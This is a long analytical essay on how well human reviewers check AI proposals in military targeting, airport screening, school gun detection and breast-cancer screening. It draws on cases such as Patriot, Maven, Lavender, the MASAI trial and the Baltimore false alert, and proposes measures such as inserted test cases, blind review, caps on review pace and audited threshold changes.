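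In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 after misclassifying them, killing three people. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a chain of human and technical failures. Army guidance from 2002 had made automatic engagement the default, because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said the training relied on rote drills and gave crews little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War probably added to the crews' trust in the system.

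In some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, which required human approval to fire, and an operator approved the engagement of a wrongly identified track.

The Navy relies more on its crews. Several sailors help identify each radar track, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction. But scepticism has also led to disaster. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship that was fighting Iranian boats at the time, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

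The comparison suggests that orders and training affect how readily people approve a machine's output. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because it covers only a few accidents and doesn't count the identifications that crews got right. The Navy manual also came three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned.

### Rapid approval in Maven

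The officer who summed up work on Maven as "Accept. Accept. Accept." was describing quick agreement with the algorithm's conclusions. The work could also be busy. Kraus reports that in 2022 the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find possible Russian targets and passed their locations to Ukraine. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, or one every five and a half minutes around the clock. Its staff may have looked at many more detections, since these figures include only the locations it passed on.

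One officer's recollection isn't enough to tell how many of the accepted detections were wrong. Accepting a label quickly may also do little harm if someone checks the target before a strike. The Ukrainians, who did the firing, could make their own checks. But a person further along the chain may assume that the first reviewer looked carefully, and so trust a quick "accept" more than they should.

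Kraus thinks such approvals narrow the gap between AI-assisted and fully automated targeting. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps in 2022, later told Manson that Maven was a weapons system and that all of this work would eventually be automated.

### Lavender's movable cut-off

The most detailed public account of people approving a machine's targets comes from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published with the Israeli news site Local Call, quotes six Israeli intelligence officers who served in that war. They described Lavender as software that scored people instead of objects in images. Like the gate described here, the process they described had a score, a cut-off and a human check.

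According to the officers, Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for them in other people's data. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar system and gives examples of suspicious characteristics, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

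About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and judged that 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender had marked about 37,000 people.

The officers said that before approving an attack on a suspected junior militant, they only had to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. One senior officer, identified in the article as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

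This check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man. B. said most of the errors came from militants handing their phones to someone else, often a son or older brother. In those cases, a man's voice on the phone would have seemed to confirm the target.

If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number could be higher, because the cut-off sometimes dropped. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and on days when too few people had a high enough rating, officers attacked "at a lower threshold". People with lower ratings were presumably more likely to be civilians, and nobody in the article mentions a new accuracy check after the change. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. A source who worked with the team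 that trained it said the training data included civil defence workers, so even the 90% accuracy figure depended on whom the army counted as Hamas.

The army often bombed its targets at home, at night, with their families. Two of the officers said it was permissible to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. The officers disagreed about how long this went on. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said Lavender's lists came into general use after about two weeks.

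The Israeli military rejects this account. In its statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack. It also said that analysts had to examine every target independently and that commanders had to weigh the expected harm to civilians each time.

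The military's denial of any such prediction is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained. In the lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also said that people made the final decisions, which agrees with the military's statement. The lecture can't show how carefully people made those decisions during the war.

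Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing 2024 reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since B. could have been describing one office during a few weeks. On either account, commanders decided how much error to accept. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that such systems are meant to find more targets, not to choose them more carefully.

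If the six officers are right, automation bias is only part of the explanation. They knew about the 10% error rate and say they had instructions to treat the machine's output almost as an order. Training them to be more sceptical would not have changed those instructions. Not all of them objected. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had just lost a friend, and another officer thought checking junior militants was not worth the time.

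### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The Vincennes crew rejected a correct identification, and the students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images would have scored better by always following the cues. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, some participants doubted a robot's moral judgment even when it agreed with them. None said they had followed it blindly. But people may not notice when they defer to a machine, and they have more grounds to question its advice on a moral dilemma than its identification of a blurred aircraft.

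Experience reduced the bias among the radiologists and the readers of brain scans, but it isn't a dependable safeguard. Very experienced radiologists still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions. According to the nurse study researchers' article in AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

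Quick approval can also be the better choice, because careful reviewers reject some real targets. If 98 of 100 proposals are correct, the operator in the earlier comparison makes an average of 5.5 wrong decisions, while someone who accepts everything makes two. An operator who approves camera flights at a glance may therefore be doing the job well, but that doesn't justify approving strikes the same way, because a false strike is much worse than a miss.

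### Can one setting avoid both problems?

Raising the confirmation threshold removes many false proposals, but operators get used to approving the rest. A lower threshold keeps them suspicious but can tire them. The table compares three thresholds for a hypothetical model and an operator who has a *d*′ of 2, considers wrong approvals and wrong rejections equally bad, and knows how often the proposals are right.

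| | Low threshold | Medium threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets proposed per day | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| False detections proposed per day | 90 | 8 | 0.12 |
| Precision | 10% | 50% | 98% |
| Real targets approved per day | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| False detections approved per day | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Share of false proposals caught | 98% | 84% | 17% |

The high threshold leads to the fewest wrong approvals because the model sends so few false proposals, even though the operator catches only 17% of them. An operator accepting most errors is therefore not a sufficient reason to lower the threshold. At the low threshold, a wary operator rejects more than half of the real targets, so the fewest are found, and still approves the most false ones. The calculation also leaves out the fatigue of judging 100 proposals a day. The medium threshold finds the most targets and might suit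 camera flights, but it leads to more than one wrong approval a day, which would be far too many for strikes.

The high threshold looks safe only while the model stays accurate. Suppose the other side sets out convincing decoys and the model begins to propose six of them a day along with the six real targets, so its precision drops to 50%. An operator who knew this would approve about one decoy a day. An operator who still expects 98% precision would approve about five, which is 50 times as many false detections as before the decoys appeared. That operator might not find out for weeks if nobody reports what the strikes hit.

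No single threshold can both filter out most false proposals and keep operators used to rejecting them. Commanders can set a lower threshold for cameras than for weapons, so that the operators who approve strikes don't see most of the false proposals but others still do. But the operators who approve strikes need to see wrong proposals regularly to be ready for decoys, and a threshold strict enough for strikes removes nearly all of them.

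## How can sign-off be made a real check?

Supervisors can insert proposals they know to be wrong, to give operators practice in rejecting them. Many countries require airports to use a similar system, threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to the X-ray images of passengers' bags. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, a screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test, and screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard have to retrain.

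### Inserting proposals with known answers

Inserted cases lead operators to expect more false proposals. In the earlier example with ten proposals a day, 98% of them correct, the best policy for an operator who considered both kinds of mistake equally bad resulted in accepting 83% of the false ones. Inserting one false proposal a day raises the share of false ones from 2% to 11%, and the best policy then results in accepting only 52% of them. Not counting the inserted cases, wrong approvals fall from one every six days to one every ten. But the operator also rejects a real target about every five days instead of every two months, a trade-off that is worthwhile for strikes but not for camera flights.

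The probe study tested this idea in laboratory searches for rare targets and reported a benefit beyond training. But the inserted cases have to look genuine, because an operator who can recognize the fakes will pass every test and may still approve real errors. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners rate a representative sample of the airport images, and the screeners saw artefacts in 24% of them. Past mistakes make better test cases. One example is a tractor that the model scored 0.93 as a launcher before a patrol identified it.

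Operators will approve some of the false cases inserted to test them, so the software has to block every inserted case before it can reach an aircraft or a weapon. Supervisors who don't trust the block can replay recorded shifts on a separate system, which is safer, but the operators then know they are being tested.

Suppose supervisors insert 20 known false proposals and the operator rejects 14. The catch rate is 14/20, or 70%. Luck matters a lot with so few cases. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate a 95% confidence interval for a share *p* measured on *n* cases, gives

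(*p* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)) / (1 + 3.84/*n*),

which here runs from about 48% to 85%. The operator may be missing one false proposal in seven, or more than half of them. With 140 rejections out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 63% and 76%, but at one insertion a day that takes more than six months. Supervisors can pool several operators to get an answer sooner, though a good average can hide one person who approves everything.

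They also need to insert known true cases, because an operator who rejected every proposal would have a perfect catch rate. If they insert 20 of those too and the operator rejects one, the wrongful rejection rate is 5%.

### Why the approval rate is not enough

How often operators approve proposals doesn't show whether they catch errors. In an invented example, two operators each review 100 proposals, 90 of them correct, and each approves 90, but one could have rejected all 10 incorrect proposals while the other approved them all.

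| | Careful operator | Operator who rejects ten at random |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals approved | 90 | 90 |
| False proposals rejected | 10 | 1 |
| False proposals approved | 0 | 9 |
| Real targets rejected | 0 | 9 |

Approval rates don't measure the quality of review, because a perfect review and a worthless one can produce the same rate. A rising rate may mean that the model has improved or that the operator has stopped looking. If a commander demanded more rejections as proof of care, operators could reject detections at random.

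The rate becomes useful once the known-answer tests have measured the operator. Let *r* be the share of ordinary proposals that the operator rejects, *k* the catch rate, and *w* the share of real targets wrongly rejected. The share of ordinary proposals that are false is then

(*r* − *w*) / (*k* − *w*).

If the operator rejects 10% of proposals, with *k* at 0.70 and *w* at 0.05, about 7.7% of the proposals are false. The operator wrongly approves 30% of those, or about 2.3% of all proposals. Given the uncertainty in the catch rate, the share wrongly approved could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. If the operator rejects at random, *k* and *w* are equal and the formula divides by zero, because the rejection rate no longer depends on how many proposals are false.

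Operators' confidence is a poor substitute for a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people programmed with an AI agent whose work sometimes had hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed the defects, and many had made only generic checks.

### Judging the image before seeing the score

An operator who reads "launcher, 0.96" before looking at the image may search it for signs of a launcher. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score anchored on it, and their decisions were no more accurate.

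One remedy is to show the image without a label or score and have the operator record what it contains. In ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening study summarized in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's result. A case with a high enough AI score went to a consensus meeting even if no radiologist had flagged it. Adding the AI as an independent third reader did better than conventional reading.

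People sometimes abandon an answer even after recording it, as they did in the missile experiment when a robot gave random advice. But if the system stores both the first and final answers, a supervisor can count how often an operator switched and, for the inserted cases, check whether switching helped.

Even if the system hides the confidence score, an operator who knows that only detections above 0.80 become proposals can tell that the score is high. To make the judgement blind, the system would have to mix in unmarked detections from the middle band, which would take up review time.

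Showing the raw evidence beside the label has had mixed results. It helped people judge alarms in the simulated chemical plant but made no significant difference for the nurses. Some of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were shown evidence of a defect and misread it. Last month's image of the same spot, or a map of known farms and schools, is more likely to expose an error than an enlarged copy of the image the model mislabeled.

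### Written reasons and second reviewers

Requiring operators to give a reason for each acceptance makes them pause and leaves a record for investigators. But operators can end up entering the same stock reason, such as "looks like a launcher", 50 times a day. A more useful form would ask for information unavailable to the model, such as which other source supports the identification, and would let the operator answer "none". There is little good evidence on such forms, or on most of these measures. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, with few studies of what people do at work.

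The evidence for a second reviewer is better, thanks to decades of breast screening. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) suggests that a second reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, or about one for every 2,300 extra readings. In Norway, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and if either finds it suspicious, the case goes to a consensus meeting. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 Norwegian cancers that an older AI model had not placed in its highest risk group. In 23 of them, only one of the two radiologists had rated the images normal.

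For a strike, the equivalent rule would let either reviewer veto the proposal. That would stop more false proposals, as in the earlier example of a second operator, but it would also lose more real targets. If each reviewer independently rejects 5% of real targets by mistake, the pair would reject almost 10%.

### Enough time, and no penalty for refusing

Americans for Responsible Innovation bases its proposed five-second minimum partly on a laboratory study of how long drivers in automated cars need to understand a traffic situation. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture, and that extra time helps less after about seven. The group describes five seconds as the minimum time in which judgement is possible at all. But a timer can't make operators look at the screen, and if they learn to wait it out, the log will show five seconds for every approval, even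 when nobody looked.

A cap on proposals per hour should be based on how long a proper check takes. If comparing a proposal with older imagery and a second source takes five minutes, 20 people can check 240 proposals an hour, about a quarter of the 1,000 decisions that Army leaders hope for. The main objection to a cap is that attacks come in surges, so a real launcher may be among the proposals over the limit. To reduce that risk, the system can sort the queue by urgency, and commanders can assign more reviewers. Proposals that nobody reaches should wait or lapse, because approving them automatically when time ran out would mean the least human control in the busiest hours.

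Operators also need to be able to reject a target without being penalized. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists this among its conditions for oversight, specifying that overriding the machine should not hurt an operator's career where managers measure throughput. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form with six fields, a tired operator has a reason to approve. A third button for "can't tell" would let operators send a camera instead of a weapon in doubtful cases. Some operators may then reject too many targets to avoid responsibility, which the inserted true cases would reveal.

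Reminders to stay alert are easier to introduce than these measures, but weaker. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent warnings for inattentive drivers. Kahn and colleagues report that users could ignore some of the new safety features, and within months the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

### The Swedish mammography trial

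The best-tested example of using scores to decide how much human review a case gets is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each whole-number score, and the score determined how much human review the examination got.

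| Risk score | Share of examinations | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | about 70% | One radiologist |
| 8–9 | about 20% | One radiologist, who reads the images first without the software's marks and then with them |
| 10 | about 10% | Two radiologists, with marks shown in the same way |

The designers left marks off examinations with lower scores to avoid distracting the radiologists or causing false alarms. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they told radiologists to call the woman back for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

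Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The raw counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next appointment or within two years.

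| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found more cancers with the software, raised no more false alarms, and did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers were 12% less common, but chance could explain that difference. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

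The result supports giving the most human attention to the highest scores, as a targeting gate does. The trial tested the routing, the marks and the visible scores together, so it can't show which helped most. It also covered only one country, one make of X-ray machine and one AI system, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

The trial's design differs from what targeting needs in two ways. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial had no detection floor and offers no support for hiding low scores. Its rule for the riskiest 1% also made agreement with the software the default, which is reasonable when a mistake means further tests for a healthy woman, but for a strike the default has to be to reject the software's detection.

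The trial's other advantage is that the researchers found out who had cancer. Pathologists examined tissue from the women radiologists called back, and a cancer registry recorded later diagnoses for everyone else. An army has no such registry, a strike can destroy the evidence of what it hit, and an opponent may hide the damage or lie about it. If an operator rejects a real launcher, the launcher drives away, and nobody connects its later rocket fire with that decision. Even with nearly complete feedback on 106,000 women, the researchers found only 175 interval cancers and could not tell whether the software had reduced their number. Exercises with known vehicles, inserted cases and investigations after strikes can supply part of the missing feedback, though none reproduces an enemy who is trying to deceive the model.

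### Baltimore: a cancelled alert that still brought police

On the evening of 20 October 2025, gun-detection software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Allen had been eating Doritos. Police arrived about 20 minutes later, and Allen says they pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him.

The reviewers made the right decision well before the police arrived. The software, made by Omnilert, issued its alert at 7:04 pm. By 7:06 three officials, one of them working with the police, had reviewed and cancelled it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first patrol arrived at 7:23, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

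Maryland's inspector general for education found that the position and angle of Allen's hand had helped trigger the alert, and that the principal had not noticed the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The school system says it notifies principals only for awareness, but this principal set off the armed response.

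Four students sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026. They allege that the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?*. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their accusation that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district did have a procedure for false alerts, and it produced the correct answer within two minutes, but it did not control what the other recipients did. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the inspector general's warning that the schools lose control over alert notifications once police are involved.

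False alerts were routine. Omnilert's monitoring process filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged, and fewer than 1% of the alerts it passed on to the schools required a call to the police. For every 10,000 flagged objects, that means about 400 alerts and fewer than four police calls. (Some of the other alerts involved replica weapons, so they weren't all detection errors.)

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that oversight depends on errors that people can detect, overseers able to identify them, and interventions that work. At Kenwood only the intervention failed. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, and having staff use the company's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format. A stronger fix would be to send the alert to principals only after someone has validated it. That would delay the warning about a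 real gun by a minute or two, so a school may prefer to warn the principal early. In that case the image should carry its current status wherever anyone forwards it, and the police dispatcher should check that status before sending a patrol.

A weapon can have the same fault. After a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In the next friendly-fire shooting, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The director had forgotten, or had never known, that making the launchers ready amounted to approving the attack.

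A sign-off step is safer if the weapon can't act without a current approval for that target, and if a rejection removes the proposal from every downstream list. Teams can test the removal by sending a dummy proposal through the system, rejecting it, and checking that no aircraft, unit or planning screen still shows it as live.

### Updates, drift and authorised changes

Even a gate that passes every test will change when its supplier updates the model. Larsen and colleagues ran two versions of the software used in the Swedish trial on 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. The table shows how many received a score of 10, the score that called for a second radiologist in the Swedish trial.

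| Scored 10 | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| All 117,709 examinations | 11,963 | 12,605 |
| 737 cancers found at screening | 642 | 689 |
| 200 interval cancers | 90 | 89 |
| 3,071 callbacks that found no cancer | 774 | 963 |

The newer version is better overall, though it also gave its top score of 10 to 24% more of the cases in which radiologists had raised a false alarm. The number of interval cancers scored 10 fell by only one, but 23 cancers had moved up to that score and 24 had moved down from it. An updated targeting model could similarly propose as many targets as before while missing a type of launcher that it used to find. To notice this, a team has to run both versions on the same logged images and compare the results case by case.

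Operating conditions can also change even if the model doesn't. For this reason, the Alan Turing Institute's *Confidence Thresholding* lists fixed thresholds as a weakness of the method and calls for continuing monitoring. Some warning signs can be tracked without knowing what was actually there, such as the number of detections per square kilometre, the spread of scores, and the share of proposals that operators reject.

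In the earlier decoy example, the number of proposals doubled from about six a day to 12. If proposals arrived independently, a day with 12 or more would occur by chance about once in 44 days, so one such day proves little. Three days averaging 12 would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Real vehicles travel in convoys, which makes the counts more erratic, so a team should set its alarm level from past data. The alarm also can't distinguish decoys from an approaching armoured brigade, so when it goes off, someone should check a sample on the ground or with another sensor.

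When monitoring does reveal a change, engineers have to recalibrate the scores, reset both cut-offs and repeat the known-answer tests. They should not be able to do it alone, and neither should a commander who is short of targets. A useful record of a changed cut-off would include

- the old and new values, the model version, and the places and object types affected;
- who asked for the change, who authorised it and why;
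- the expected effect on false proposals and missed targets, from a replay of logged data;
- the date on which the change lapses unless someone renews it.

The expiry date matters most in an emergency. The commander of a base under rocket fire may have good reason to lower the threshold for camera flights and need to do it within minutes, without waiting for a committee. Automatic expiry after a day would keep the emergency setting from becoming the normal one. Sending a copy of each record to someone outside the chain of command would make it harder to relax a threshold out of public view, as British police chiefs did.

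### Accrediting the model and testing the gate

NGA, which runs Maven's imagery models, has begun to accredit such models under its Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models programme. It evaluates their accuracy, reliability and security, and records the findings in a short standard document called a "model card". MeriTalk (2025) reports that by May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one from its own Maven programme and one from another intelligence agency. The programme gives buyers and users a common standard for judging models, but NGA is assessing its own work when it evaluates a Maven model.

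Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Suppliers would have to demonstrate qualities including robustness, oversight and explainability, and disclose known failure modes and appropriate uses. The group's main argument is that a buyer has little power to change a design once units depend on it. Certification would be more valuable if it involved independent testers, like the laboratory that examined the British police software.

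A certificate for a model doesn't cover much of what determines the error rate, including the cut-offs, the operators, the pace of work and the place. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes two ways to check human oversight under the EU AI Act. An inspector can use a checklist that asks, for example, whether the overseer has been trained and has a stop button, or researchers can measure whether people in that role prevent errors. Baltimore County might have done well on a checklist, because its reviewers could cancel an alert and it told investigators that it had trained its administrators, although it could not produce attendance records. Measuring error prevention takes more time and requires people skilled in experiments. For a military gate, they would also need clearance to see the images.

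Certifiers could therefore test the complete gate with ordinary operators, realistic workloads and inserted errors, and state the conditions under which the certificate is valid. A new model version, a lower threshold or a move from desert to city would require at least a partial retest. The drawback is that a unit may keep using a worse model for months while the better one awaits a certificate, so testers need a quick procedure for small updates.

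Audits can also find a fault that nobody fixes. Undercover investigators for the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general tried to get simulated weapons and explosives past airport screeners, and reported serious concerns. Kristi Noem, then the department's secretary, told lawmakers under oath that the department had carried out all the recommendations. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that a memo from the inspector general in March undercut that testimony. An auditor who finds that operators approve most of the false strike proposals would need the power to suspend the gate, or direct access to someone who has that power.
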